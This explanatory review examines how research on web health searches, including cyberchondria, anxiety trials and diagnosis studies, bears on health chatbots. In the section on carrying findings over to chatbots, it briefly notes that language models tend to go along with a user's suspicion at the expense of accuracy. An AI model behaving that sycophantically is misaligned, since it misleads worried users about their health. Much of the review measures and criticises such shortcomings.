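# What research on web health searches predicts about chatbots and users' beliefs

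## How does asking a chatbot about health differ from searching the web?

Online health information seeking means using any internet tool to look up symptoms, illnesses, tests or treatments. People have done this for nearly as long as the public web has existed, and for about two decades researchers have studied whether it makes them more anxious, whether it leads them to the right diagnosis, what they come to believe about treatments, and how they then deal with their doctors. Most of that research concerns search engines such as Google, which return a list of pages. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which have spread since the end of 2022, write their own answers instead. They are conversational programs built on large language models, software that has learned to write from very large amounts of text. How far the older findings apply to chatbots depends on which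 differences between the two tools affect what people end up believing.

### A search and a conversation, step by step

A woman who feels dizzy and wants to use a search engine first has to turn the feeling into a query, usually a few words long. Her choice of words determines much of what she sees, since "dizzy when standing up" and "dizziness brain tumor" bring up different pages. The engine ranks the pages in its index and shows her their titles with a line or two of text. She opens one, goes back, and perhaps opens another. If the two disagree, she has to decide which to believe.

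People who search the web for health information choose what to read, but usually from only the few results ranked highest. According to the summary in *Health Information Literacy and Competencies of Information Age Students*, a 2002 study by Gunther Eysenbach and Christian Köhler found that health searchers explored only the first few links. Many never read the "about us" page or learned who owned the site. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's answers to 3,610 health questions, covers only the first five ordinary results for each, since earlier work suggests that users read down to about the fifth.

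People can describe their situation to a chatbot instead of composing a search query. Tiffany Davis, a Texan who takes weight-loss injections, told the Associated Press that she will "let ChatGPT know my status, how I'm feeling," in a report carried by PBS (2026). The model then writes one answer. It may draw on web pages it has chosen, or only on what it learned in training, in which case there may be no page for the user to open.

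In May 2026, Hua, Na and Ayubcha told ChatGPT-5.5, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" They report the reply in *CARE-BENCH* (2026). It began with instructions to sit or lie down and sip water. It then gave a long list of danger signs, from chest pain to trouble speaking, any of which would justify an emergency call, followed by common causes such as dehydration and poor sleep. The chatbot waited until the end to ask whether the room was spinning, whether the user had eaten, and whether she could walk steadily. A search engine would not have asked these questions. But Hua and colleagues judged that the situation called for only those questions and a brief safety warning, and a dizzy reader might never reach the questions.

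They also measured how common the pattern is. Their benchmark tests triage, deciding how urgently someone needs care and where to get it, by giving a model a patient's account in stages. The 11 models they tested often recommended care too early, even when instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented. When the right move was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of replies made that their main action. Another model scored each reply by the main action it communicated, so a reply could contain a question and still count as a failure. The figure therefore reflects whether chatbots wait for answers more than whether they ask questions.

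Human experts seem to converse differently from language models. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes experiments in which dermatologists secretly wrote a chatbot's replies. Users sent more messages and answered more questions than people talking to a language model did.

Search engines and chatbots also have different information about the user. A search engine has the query, a rough location and perhaps past searches. A chatbot has everything the user has typed in the conversation, and some products keep information from earlier ones. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, can take in medical records and Apple Health data, according to Alberta Doctors' Digest. Microsoft launched Copilot Health in March, and it keeps health conversations separate from the rest of Copilot, according to Fortune (2026). Tailoring answers to information about the user is called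 personalization.

Chatbots and search engines also differ in how they suggest follow-up steps. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), a comparison of information seeking with ChatGPT and with Google, distinguishes steps that people think of themselves from those the technology proposes. Google has long proposed some in panels of related searches, while ChatGPT suggests the next prompt within the conversation. The paper raises the concern that this convenience takes control of the process away from the person asking.

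| Feature | Web search | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evidence | The engine ranks pages; the user decides which to open | The model, as it writes the answer |
| How many sources the user sees | Several, mostly from the top of the list | One answer, sometimes with links |
| Can it ask questions? | Hardly; it can suggest other queries | Yes, though it often gives advice first |
| What it knows of the user | The query, location, perhaps past searches | The conversation so far; in some products, earlier ones and medical records |
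| Tone | Differs from page to page; written for a general reader | Fluent, coherent, addressed to one person |
| When it ends | When the user stops wording queries and opening pages | Whenever the user stops; there is always another reply |

The review *Dr. Google vs. Dr. ChatGPT in Online Health Self-Consultation* (2026), which covers 63 studies from 2023 to 2025, supports several of these rows. Users valued ChatGPT's answers for their clarity, coherence and apparent empathy, but had trouble telling where the content came from. Google's results were easier to trace and check, but they were fragmented and more often commercial. The review also estimates that ChatGPT invented between 31 and 45% of its references. That estimate is probably out of date because newer models have replaced the ones studied, but chatbot answers and search results still differ in form.

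### Search engines that also write answers

The table treats web search and chatbots as separate, but searches that return only links are becoming rare. Google and Bing now often place a summary written by a language model above the links; Google calls its version AI Overviews. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) found that 60% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they read such summaries, 30% said they did not, and the rest were unsure.

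A search page with a summary on top combines features of a chatbot and a web search. The reader gets a single written answer, as from a chatbot, but no follow-up questions. The ordinary results are still underneath, so she can see when sources disagree. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, ran 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care through Google. In 33% of cases, the AI Overview was inconsistent with the featured snippet, a highlighted answer on the same results page.

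People told to "search the web" in a 2010 study got links, but many people given the same instruction in a 2026 study may have also got an AI-written summary. Unless the researchers turned these summaries off or recorded them, a comparison between "search" and "chatbot" is partly a comparison between two language models.

### How common each practice is

By the early 2010s, it was common for people in the United States to look up their own symptoms online. Pew Research Center's *Health Online 2013* (2013) reports that 59% of adults had looked for health information online in the past year, and that 35% had at some time gone online to work out what condition they or someone else might have. Of those who had looked for health information, 77% had started their latest inquiry at a search engine and 13% at a specialized site such as WebMD.

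Chatbots have come close to that level within four years of ChatGPT's release. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for Pew in June 2026 and found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of all adults used them to diagnose symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. In a poll by the health policy organization KFF (2026) that ended in early March, 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year.

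Other surveys report lower numbers, mainly because their questions are narrower. In late 2025, Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 adults and found that about one in four had used AI for health in the previous 30 days (West Health, 2026). In May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. In a July 2026 YouGov poll that asked where people turned first, only 8% named an AI tool, compared with 24% for a search engine and 22% for a health professional.

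Chatbots have mostly added to the older sources of health information rather than replacing them. In KFF's March poll, 68% of adults had used a search engine for health in the past year and 80% had asked a professional, so the groups overlap. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has often searched the web for it too, which makes it hard to tell which of the two changed her mind.

The reasons people give for using chatbots match the table fairly well. The most common is getting information quickly, which 65% of AI health users in KFF's March poll called a major reason. In YouGov's survey, 22% of adults saw an advantage in being able to ask follow-up questions, 21% in not feeling judged and 20% in answers that fit their own question, while a third saw no advantage. KFF also found that 13% of all adults had put personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, into an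 AI tool.

### What people ask

Unlike surveys, company logs don't depend on users' memory, and the largest published set on health comes from Microsoft. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, analyzed more than 500,000 health conversations that people around the world had with the consumer version of Copilot in January 2026. Software removed names and other identifying details, and a language model then wrote a short summary of each conversation. A classifier sorted the conversations into 12 categories of purpose, and clinical scientists compared its labels with their own on a sample.

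General health information made up just over 40% of the conversations. Nearly one in five were about a personal symptom or condition. In the symptom category, a third of conversations were about new or unexpected symptoms, and about 13% were about lab or imaging results. Personal questions were more common on phones than on desktop computers, and their share rose in the evening and at night, when few clinics are open.

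The one-in-five figure is probably too low because the classifier labels unclear cases as general information. For example, someone who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may be curious or may have just taken it. The sample also comes from one product in one month, January, when people make health resolutions. The most serious limit for studying beliefs is that the logs end with the conversation, so Costa-Gomes and colleagues could not see how users understood the answers or whether they later sought care.

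People may ask chatbots about someone else's health less often than they search the web about it. In Pew's 2012 survey, 39% of people said their latest online health inquiry was entirely about someone else, and another 15% said it was about both themselves and someone else. In the Copilot logs, only one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned another person. The measures are very different, since Pew covered all health topics and relied on people's own accounts, and this may partly explain the gap. If the gap is real, the person asking a chatbot is more likely to be the patient, who has more to fear from the answer than a relative or friend does.

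### Carrying a finding from search to chatbots

Suppose a study finds that people who look up symptoms online become more worried than they have reason to be, an effect Ryen White and Eric Horvitz studied under the name cyberchondria. That finding is relevant to chatbots, but it doesn't show that they have the same effect just because people ask them the same questions. Predicting a chatbot's effect requires identifying what about searching caused the excess worry, and then whether a chatbot keeps, strengthens or removes that cause.

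People searching the web tend to open only the first few links, plausibly because checking more sources takes time and effort. A chatbot probably makes checking harder, because the user has to leave the conversation to find a second opinion. If so, chatbot users will compare sources even less than searchers did, and will miss disagreements like those that Hu and colleagues found on a single results page. This could make their beliefs less accurate, but relying on the chatbot helps them if its answer is better than the pages they would have opened.

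A search engine matches words, so a query that names a feared disease brings back pages about that disease. A chatbot can weigh the fear against the other details the user gives, or ask about it, which should weaken the effect of naming the disease. But it can also go along with the user's suspicion, because language models tend to agree with people at the expense of accuracy (sycophancy). An experiment is needed to find out which tendency is stronger, because the features of the two tools aren't enough to predict it.

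A web page lists causes that do not apply to a reader because it cannot take her age or medicines into account. A chatbot could ask about these first. However, the models in Hua and colleagues' test mostly answered before they had the facts, and a chatbot that does this can still list causes that do not apply to the user.

Any test of such a prediction has to account for differences between the people who use each tool. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 60% of adults who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, against 21% of those who were more concerned. Chatbot users were also more often under 50, college-educated and well-off. If their beliefs differ from those of people who only search, the chatbot may not be the cause. Randomly assigning people to one tool or the other solves this problem. AI summaries make a useful third group because they supply a single written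 answer without the conversation. An effect that appears with both summaries and chatbots probably comes from the single answer, while an effect that appears only with chatbots suggests that the conversation is responsible.

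## Does looking up symptoms make people more anxious?

Around 1999, journalists began writing about "cyberchondria," unfounded worry that comes from reading about symptoms online. In *Cyberchondria* (2009), Microsoft researchers White and Horvitz used search data to study whether search results give a false picture of how likely serious illnesses are, and how often people who look up a common symptom go on to look up a serious disease.

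### Search results and the real odds

For each of three symptoms, White and Horvitz chose two mostly harmless causes and one serious one. They counted how often each cause appeared with its symptom in 40 million pages sampled from across the web, in the top ten results from Microsoft's search engine, and in the top ten from MSN Health and Fitness, a specialist health site. They used these counts to calculate a weight for each cause.

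| Symptom | Cause | Web sample | Top ten search results | Specialist site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | Tension | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Headache | Caffeine withdrawal | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Headache | Brain tumor | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Muscle twitches | Harmless twitching | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Muscle twitches | Muscle strain | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Muscle twitches | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
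| Chest pain | Heartburn | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Chest pain | Indigestion | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Chest pain | Heart attack | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

The weights for each symptom add up to 1, so each is a cause's share of the three causes counted. Brain tumors had a share of 0.03 in the web sample and 0.26 in the top search results. In reality, about 1 in 10,000 people in the United States develops a brain tumor each year.

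That yearly figure is a base rate, the frequency of an illness before anyone takes symptoms into account. A person with a headache wants to know how likely a tumor is given the headache, but headaches are so common that having one hardly changes the odds. If everyone with a brain tumor had headaches and half of the whole population did, the chance of a tumor given a headache would be twice the base rate, or about 1 in 4,300.

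Chest pain is a harder case, because heart attacks are common in some groups. White and Horvitz cite yearly rates of a first major cardiovascular event of 0.3% for men aged 35 to 44 and 7.4% for men aged 85 to 94. The search engine gave people the same results page if they typed the same words, so a page mostly about heart attacks may sensibly warn a man of 85 but needlessly frighten a woman of 25.

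These proportions matter only if readers take them as a guide to the odds, and many do. White and Horvitz surveyed 515 Microsoft employees who searched the web for health information. Nearly a quarter always or often treated the order of the results as a ranking of the illnesses by likelihood, and more than three quarters had done so at least once. The researchers connect this to two known errors of judgment. People tend to neglect base rates and to think something is likely when examples of it come easily to mind, as examples of brain tumors do for someone who has just read four pages about them.

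Readers' own clicks may also make search results more alarming. Search engines treat clicks as a sign that a page is relevant, so if worried people choose the frightening pages, those pages may move up the list for everyone. White and Horvitz suggested this in 2009. They later found evidence in search logs for the first part of this, that people favor frightening pages, according to *Web Use for Symptom Appraisal of Physical Health Conditions*, a review of 32 studies by Mueller, Jay and colleagues (2017). Words such as "malignant" and "tumor" in a result's caption made people more likely to click on it, and "benign" made them less likely to.

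### From a headache to a brain tumor in one session

To see what searchers did with such results, White and Horvitz analyzed 11 months of records from a browser toolbar whose users had agreed to share their activity. They picked out 8,732 people who had searched for at least one of 12 common symptoms, such as headache, fatigue or a rash. A session began with a query and ended after 30 minutes without activity. Software labeled a session an escalation if a query after the symptom search named a serious illness linked to that symptom or added a grave word such as "severe," and a non-escalation if a later query named a common, mostly harmless cause.

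Of 11,158 sessions with a symptom, 5.3% escalated, 7.4% moved to a benign explanation and 87.3% showed no change. The 5.3% is a minimum, because the software could detect only the pairs of symptoms and illnesses on its list, and a manual check showed that it had missed many escalations.

People viewed an average of 29 pages in sessions that escalated, compared with 16 in sessions that moved to a benign cause. More of the medical pages in the escalated sessions came from government, university and nonprofit sites, so unreliable websites don't seem to be the main explanation. White and Horvitz suggest that reading more pages gives a searcher more chances to come across a serious illness. It is just as plausible that people read more pages because they are already frightened.

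They also found that 230 people had at least one escalation and 491 had at least one non-escalation, with only 21 people in both groups. They took this as a sign that some people are predisposed to escalate. However, people in the study averaged only 2.3 sessions with a symptom, and most of those sessions showed no change, so few people had much chance to appear in both groups.

Search logs can't show whether anyone became anxious. A person who types "brain tumor treatment" after "headache" may be terrified or just curious. White and Horvitz acknowledged this and broadened their definition for the log study to include heightened interest in serious illness. Their 5.3% figure measures changes in what people looked up, whether or not those people became anxious.

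### What searchers report about their own anxiety

In the survey of Microsoft employees reported in *Experiences with Web Search on Medical Concerns and Self Diagnosis* (White and Horvitz, 2009), 38.5% said online health information had at some time made them more anxious about a condition they thought they had, and 50.3% said it had at some time made them less anxious. These were separate questions, and one person could answer yes to both. The answers don't show that the web calms more people than it alarms on a typical day, because someone who had been calmed once and frightened twenty times would count once in each percentage.

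The respondents were also unusual. They worked for a technology company, their average age was 36, and only about 10% of the people invited took part. Those who became more anxious from searching mostly blamed the content of the pages, including mentions of serious illnesses (64%), words such as "fatal" (41%), and a lack of harmless explanations (36%). Calming experiences often came from reading authoritative sources or comparing several websites.

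Other surveys give very different figures. Mueller and colleagues describe a survey of patients waiting to see a gastroenterologist. Among those who had searched the web, 77% reported no change in anxiety, 21% an increase and 2% a decrease. In *The effect of Dr Google on doctor–patient encounters in primary care*, about 30% of respondents were worried after searching and about 60% were not reassured. The review *eHealth literacy in emergency care* includes one study in which 39.9% of participants became anxious or worried while searching, and another in which about 70% often or always felt anxious afterwards.

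Some of this spread comes from the wording, because some surveys ask about "ever" and others about "usually" or "often or always." It also depends on who is surveyed. Surveys in waiting rooms leave out anyone who searched, felt better and stayed home, so they probably overstate how often searching causes worry. To say how a search affected them, people in all of these surveys also have to guess how they would have felt without it.

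### Why the correlations do not settle the direction

Psychologists have asked whether people who worry more about their health also search more. They use questionnaires to measure health anxiety, which is excessive worry about having or getting a serious illness. *The relationships between health anxiety, online health information seeking, and cyberchondria* (McMullan, Berle and colleagues, 2018) combined 20 studies with 7,373 participants. Across ten of these studies, the correlation between health anxiety and searching for health information was 0.34, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Individual studies ranged from 0.07 to 0.55. Wang, Hu and colleagues later analyzed 16 studies and found a correlation of 0.28.

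A correlation of 0.34 means differences in health anxiety account for about 12% of the differences in how much people search. Most searching therefore has other causes, such as a new diagnosis, a sick child or curiosity.

In the other ten studies, McMullan and colleagues found a much higher correlation of 0.62 between health anxiety and cyberchondria. Unlike White and Horvitz, psychologists use that word to mean excessive or repeated searching that causes distress. All ten studies measured it with the Cyberchondria Severity Scale, which includes questions about how often searching leaves a person worried or panicked. People who are anxious about illness will tend to score high on these questions whatever searching does to them, so part of the correlation comes from the overlap between the feelings the two questionnaires measure.

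The scores on the separate parts of the scale fit this explanation. Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum*, found that health anxiety correlated most strongly with the items on distress (0.66) and less strongly with those on searches that interrupt other activities (0.46). But the correlation was still 0.59 for the items on repeated searching and use of many sources, so similar wording doesn't fully explain the relationship.

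Eighteen of McMullan's 20 studies were cross-sectional, meaning that they measured people at one point in time. Such studies can't show whether anxiety makes people search, searching makes people anxious, or both. Illness can also make anxiety and searching correlate when neither causes the other. For example, a person with an unexplained lump has good reason both to worry and to look it up.

Te Poel and colleagues, in *The curious case of cyberchondria* (2016), followed 5,322 people aged 16 to 93 over four survey waves. People with more health anxiety searched more. They found initial evidence that anxiety and searching reinforced each other over time among people whose anxiety started below the clinical level, but no such evidence among people with clinical levels of health anxiety.

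The result for the clinical group is surprising, because worried people are the ones most often said to be harmed by searching. Te Poel and colleagues suggest that searching may keep their anxiety going without raising it further. Their scores may also have had less room to rise. Even in the larger group, the survey showed the order of events but not the cause, since a new symptom between two waves could increase both worry and searching.

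### Experiments on results pages and real searches

Experiments can separate these explanations by assigning people to see different results. *The Presentation of Health-Related Search Results* (Lauckner and Hsieh, 2013) tested whether the arrangement of a results page matters, using 274 students. Each student read a short written case describing a headache, chest pain, muscle twitches or abdominal pain, then saw a results page on which serious illnesses appeared either often or rarely, and either at the top or at the bottom.

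How often serious illnesses appeared in the results affected how severe the students thought the symptoms were, and where those illnesses appeared affected how likely the students thought they were to have one. Higher ratings of severity or likelihood could lead to stronger negative emotions, such as fear. The students differed only in the page they saw, so the arrangement of the results must have caused the difference. This supports White and Horvitz's suspicion that a page full of results about brain tumors misleads people. But the students were imagining a symptom. They also all saw search results, so the experiment can't show whether searching is worse than not searching.

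Mueller and colleagues describe a smaller experiment in which Aaron Norr's group assigned 56 students to read websites about either the causes of symptoms or exercise and diet. The researchers found no difference in anxiety afterwards, but with so few people, the experiment would probably have detected only a large effect.

In *Cyberchondriasis*, Pollklas, Widemann and colleagues asked 79 students in Cologne to name a symptom that concerned them and then search for it on Google for five minutes. Their average concern rose from 2.68 to 3.17 on a six-point scale, a bit less than half the usual spread between students. Only two of the 32 searches the researchers recorded included pages that presented the symptom in a catastrophic way, and most students had read ordinary health information.

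Pollklas and colleagues call this a direct harmful effect of searching, but they had no comparison group. Thinking about a sore back for five minutes might raise concern about it even without a search. Their measure makes this explanation more likely, because one of its four items was how much the symptom was on the person's mind. Another was how likely the person was to see a doctor, and seeing a doctor can be a sensible response to good information.

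The largest trial with real patients did have a comparison group. *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching* (Martin, Quaye and colleagues, 2019) recruited 300 people in the waiting rooms of two emergency departments in Baltimore. All had new symptoms that staff had judged less urgent. The researchers randomly assigned a third of them to search on Google with its health features, which showed physician-reviewed information, a third to use Google with those features turned off, and the rest not to search.

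Patients rated their anxiety from 0 (calm) to 30 (anxious) at the start and again after seeing a clinician. The median score fell from 25 to 15 among patients who used Google with health features and among those who did not search. It stayed at 20 among patients who used Google without the features. Martin and colleagues concluded that searching had not raised anxiety.

*eHealth literacy in emergency care* summarizes the trial less favorably for plain Google, saying that anxiety was significantly lower in the other two groups. But the tests Martin and colleagues report compared each group with its own starting point. A significant fall in one group and no significant fall in another doesn't establish that the two groups differ. The plain Google group also began with a lower median score, so it had less room to fall.

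The trial has weaknesses that make its reassuring result hard to generalize. Most importantly, patients rated their anxiety again only after the clinician's visit, so the trial could have missed a brief rise in anxiety in the waiting room. They searched for a median of just under four minutes, and nearly half had already looked up their symptoms before they arrived. Many started near the top of the anxiety scale, which left little room for an increase. Google employees also co-wrote the study, which examined Google's own product.

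The results from Cologne and Baltimore are compatible. Searching may cause a small, immediate rise in concern that disappears once a clinician has examined the patient. Neither study followed people who search at home with no clinician about to see them. David Levine and Ateev Mehrotra also found anxiety unchanged after a web search, but their participants looked up a written case, not their own symptoms.

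### An unchanged average can hide a worried minority

Searching could seriously harm some people even if a study finds no change in average anxiety. If searching raised one person in ten's anxiety by 4.5 points on the 30-point scale and lowered everyone else's by half a point, the average change would be zero. Martin and colleagues designed their trial to detect a difference of three points between groups, but if a tenth of the searchers had become ten points more anxious and nobody else had changed, the average would have risen by only one point.

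In each of the trial's three arms, at least three quarters of patients ended no more anxious than they began. Up to a quarter of each arm could still have ended more anxious without changing the published medians.

Several findings suggest that searching affects some people much more than others. In White and Horvitz's survey, 18 people described themselves as hypochondriacs. About two thirds of them said searching had made them more anxious at least once, compared with 37.5% of the other respondents. Only about a third said it had ever made them less anxious, compared with 51% of the others. The logs have a similar pattern. After an escalation, 480 of the 8,732 users later broke off an unrelated session to look up the same illness again. Some medical concerns interrupted more than 15% of search sessions for fewer than 20 people.

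Karmpaul Singh and Richard Brown watched people with high and low health anxiety search for one of their own symptoms for about 15 minutes. According to Schenkel and colleagues' summary, the anxious participants were more likely to escalate to frightening pages, but escalation was associated with higher anxiety in both groups. If so, anxious people may suffer more because they reach these pages more often, even if the pages affect everyone in the same way. However, participants rated their anxiety from memory after the session, and someone who remembers reading about tumors may assume it was upsetting.

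In the Cologne experiment, however, health anxiety made no difference to how much concern rose, although a general tendency toward anxious and depressed feelings did. Only nine of the 79 students scored above the threshold for likely hypochondria, so the experiment provides little evidence about people with severe health anxiety. Even with te Poel's finding for the clinical group, we still don't know who is vulnerable. People clearly react differently, but a high score on a health anxiety questionnaire may not be enough to identify those whom a search will harm.

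### Searching as a way to seek reassurance

Some people keep searching even though it upsets them. One explanation, by Vladan Starcevic and David Berle, is that anxious people search hoping for relief but find conflicting or frightening information. This makes them more anxious, so they search again to resolve the new worry.

Schenkel and colleagues favor a different account, in which searching often does bring relief and the relief is the problem. It builds on a 1990s model of health anxiety. A person notices an ordinary sensation, such as a flutter in the chest, and interprets it as a sign of disease. She becomes anxious, and to relieve the anxiety she might take her pulse, ask her husband or call a doctor. Psychologists call these actions safety behaviors. Reassurance seeking means repeatedly asking for confirmation that one is not ill, and looking up symptoms online is a newer form of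 it.

If a search calms someone frightened by a heart flutter, she learns that searching relieves her worry. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, because the reward is that something unpleasant stops. She does not learn that the flutter was harmless or that the worry would have faded by itself. At the next flutter, she is as frightened as before and has a stronger habit of searching.

Searching for symptoms calms a person only some of the time. Schenkel and colleagues argue that this irregular reward, known as intermittent reinforcement, maintains the habit. On this view, people keep searching after a frightening result because an earlier search brought relief and the next one might too, much as slot machine players continue through losses because the next pull might win.

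Starcevic and Berle's account predicts that anxiety rises right after a search, whereas Schenkel and colleagues' account predicts that it often falls and that the harm appears over weeks, as more frequent searching and persistent worry. A model by Richard Brown and colleagues allows for both. In their model, a search that removes the threat brings relief but makes another search more likely later, while one that confirms the threat leads to more searching immediately, until the person feels unable to stop.

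There is little direct evidence for the reassurance account. White and Horvitz found that users searched for symptoms in bursts, with 78.3% of queries about a symptom coming within two weeks of the first. Schenkel and colleagues take this as a possible sign of intermittent reinforcement. But many minor illnesses last less than two weeks, and people would probably stop looking up a cough when it goes away.

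Treatment studies provide somewhat better support for the idea that looking up symptoms makes people more anxious. Jill Newby and Eoin McElroy tested an online course of cognitive behavioral therapy for health anxiety, which included exercises in tracking and cutting down on health searches. Patients' cyberchondria scores fell more than those of a comparison group that received another form of help, and this drop accounted for part of the improvement in health anxiety. But the course also included other techniques, so patients may have searched less because they felt better, rather than felt better because they searched less.

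If the reassurance account is even partly correct, studies of a single session can be misleading. In experiments like the ones in Cologne and Baltimore, a search that leaves someone calmer counts as a benefit. But for a person who has searched for the same symptom every night for a month, that relief may keep the problem going.

### What a chatbot could change

Chatbots can correct the error that White and Horvitz found in search results. In 2009 they proposed that search engines show how common an illness is, ideally for the searcher's age group, above the links. A chatbot can do this in its first sentence, by telling a person with a headache that brain tumors are very rare and that tension is a far more likely cause. It can also ask about the few details that would change that assessment. And it doesn't need to show a ranked list of pages, which many searchers mistook for a ranking of diagnoses.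 For someone with one ordinary worry, a chatbot should therefore be less likely than a page of links to cause unnecessary fright.

Whether looking up symptoms makes people more anxious depends on how the answer is written. The dizziness reply that Hua and colleagues recorded, described in the previous section, listed many danger signs before the common causes. Lauckner and Hsieh's results suggest that this order is more frightening. Mentioning serious illnesses often should make the symptom seem more severe, and mentioning them early should make the reader feel more at risk. Safety warnings serve a purpose, since some dizzy people are having a stroke, but a chatbot that gives everyone the full list may recreate the alarming page of search results in a single answer.

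Trust in a source could strengthen its effect, whether it worries people or reassures them. Susanne Baumgartner and Tilo Hartmann showed people the same kind of health information either on a public health service's website or in a post on a popular forum. *Greater healthy anxiety linked to more frequent health information search*, a summary by the Centre for Studies on Human Stress, reports that health-anxious people worried more than others only when the information came from the official site. If anxious users trust a chatbot as they would a health service, its warnings should worry them more than a forum post would. By the same reasoning, its reassurance should calm them more, although the experiment did not test that.

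For people who seek reassurance repeatedly, the calming answer is the greater concern. A reader can learn from a web page that most headaches are harmless, but a chatbot can tell her that hers probably is, and it can respond to each new doubt. She may ask whether the answer still holds if the pain is on the left side, or if her aunt had a tumor. A friend would eventually lose patience and a doctor's appointment would end, but the chatbot will answer for as long as she keeps asking. That includes at night, when Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that personal health questions made up a larger share of Copilot conversations.

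The reassurance account therefore predicts that chatbots will produce more relief per session than search engines and, for some users, more sessions. It is less clear how hard the habit would be to break. Laboratory research on learning has generally found that behavior rewarded every time fades faster once the rewards stop than behavior rewarded occasionally. A chatbot that always calms the user might create a habit that forms quickly but is easier to break than compulsive searching. This would not apply if the chatbot sometimes reassured the user and sometimes listed emergencies.

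Reassurance also has limits. White and Horvitz cite earlier research in which people with hypochondria found their doctors' reassurance unconvincing. Such people may find a chatbot's reassurance no more convincing, in which case a chatbot that keeps replying would give them more to doubt.

Chatbots could also be better than search engines at noticing when someone is caught in this pattern. White and Horvitz tried to use search histories to predict which users would escalate, but measures such as the number of medical queries per day explained only about 10% of the differences between users who escalated. Schoenherr and White (2014), in *Interactions between Health Searchers and Search Engines*, later looked for clues in people's queries and histories that could help an engine choose more suitable information. Conversations contain much clearer clues, since users often state what they are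 afraid of. A chatbot would need to remember earlier conversations to recognize the fifth question about the same flutter. It could then point out the pattern and decline to go through the evidence again, as a therapist would.

These predictions are based on research on search and on how chatbots answer, not on measurements of anxiety in chatbot users. Researchers can't measure anxiety from the Copilot logs, just as White and Horvitz couldn't from their search logs. Surveys of chatbot users would have the problem that McMullan and colleagues describe, because anxious people may be more likely to use a chatbot in the first place.

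A convincing test would randomly assign people with a current symptom to use a chatbot, a search engine without AI summaries, or neither. It would measure their anxiety before they start, as soon as they finish and again the next day, without a clinician's visit in between. It would need enough people with high health anxiety to analyze them separately, because an average over everyone could hide an effect on them. It would also need to run for several weeks and count how often people come back with the same question. Anxiety should fall after a conversation whether chatbots mainly correct false alarms or mainly encourage reassurance seeking, but the repeated questions should stop only in the first case.

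## Do people diagnose themselves better with a search engine or a chatbot?

People who look up a symptom usually want to know what is wrong and whether they need a doctor. They can get one right without the other, as when a man mistakes a heart attack for a panic attack but calls an ambulance anyway. Researchers therefore score diagnosis separately from triage, which is deciding how urgently to seek care. In a study of 5,000 Americans, people became slightly better at diagnosis after searching the web, but no better at triage. In a later experiment in the UK, people using chatbots were worse at naming the illness than people using their usual sources, and no better at triage. Yet the same chatbots almost always named a plausible illness when researchers gave them the whole case.

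### What twelve minutes of searching changed

Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, recruited their 5,000 participants through a survey company in April 2019. Each participant read one of 48 vignettes and imagined it was happening to a close family member. The vignettes were written cases of fewer than 50 words, ranging from viral infections to heart attacks. Participants named the three diagnoses they thought most likely and chose one of four levels of care, from letting the problem get better on its own to calling 911. They then searched the web however they liked, for 12 minutes on average, and answered again.

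After searching, 54.0% of participants had the correct diagnosis among their three, up from 49.8%. The share who chose the right level of care went from 74.5% to 74.1%, which could easily be chance. On five-point scales, average anxiety stayed at 3.3 and average confidence at 3.8. The cases weren't obscure, since 21 primary care doctors who read them without searching got 96% of the diagnoses and 91% of the triage decisions right.

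The triage score is more lenient than it looks, because Levine and Mehrotra checked only whether people could tell cases that needed care within a day from cases that could wait longer. Someone guessing at random would be right about half the time.

Even before searching, people chose urgent care in 87% of the emergency cases, though they correctly diagnosed only 40% of them. In cases that didn't need a doctor, about 31% wanted care within a day. Searching could have helped most with these cases, by showing people that the problem would pass, but their triage did not improve here either.

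The averages moved so little partly because most people kept their first answer. About 85% kept their diagnosis and 87% their triage decision, which Levine and Mehrotra call anchoring. About half of the first diagnoses were right and did not need changing. But only 478 of the roughly 2,500 people who began with a wrong diagnosis ended with a right one.

Participants' prior knowledge seems to have mattered more than the information they found by searching. Those in poor health were right about the diagnosis 16 percentage points more often than those in excellent health, and women were right 9 points more often than men. Both gaps are larger than the 4-point gain from searching. However, only 131 participants were in poor health, so the first gap could be anywhere from 7 to 26 points.

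Like the Cologne experiment, the study had no comparison group, so some of the 4 points may come from twelve more minutes of thinking about the case. But writing down an answer first may make people more reluctant to abandon it, in which case someone who searches with an open mind would learn more than these participants did. The illness was also imaginary, so participants could not press on the sore spot to see whether it hurt, and they had little to lose by being wrong. However, the patients in Martin and colleagues' waiting-room trial had real symptoms, and searching did not make their diagnoses more accurate either.

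### From the search to the clinic

Vignettes show what people think they would do, so researchers have to observe real visits to learn whether searching changes how often people see a doctor. Studies that do this have produced conflicting results.

In *From web search to healthcare utilization* (2013), White and Horvitz tried to track whether people sought care after searching for symptoms. They used anonymized phone logs that contained search queries and the phone's distance from medical facilities, and took a query made at or near a facility as a sign that the person was getting care. The time between looking up a symptom and arriving at a facility depended on how acute the symptom was. This would happen if people used the web sensibly, but it would also happen if the web made no difference, because people with worse symptoms go to the hospital sooner anyway.

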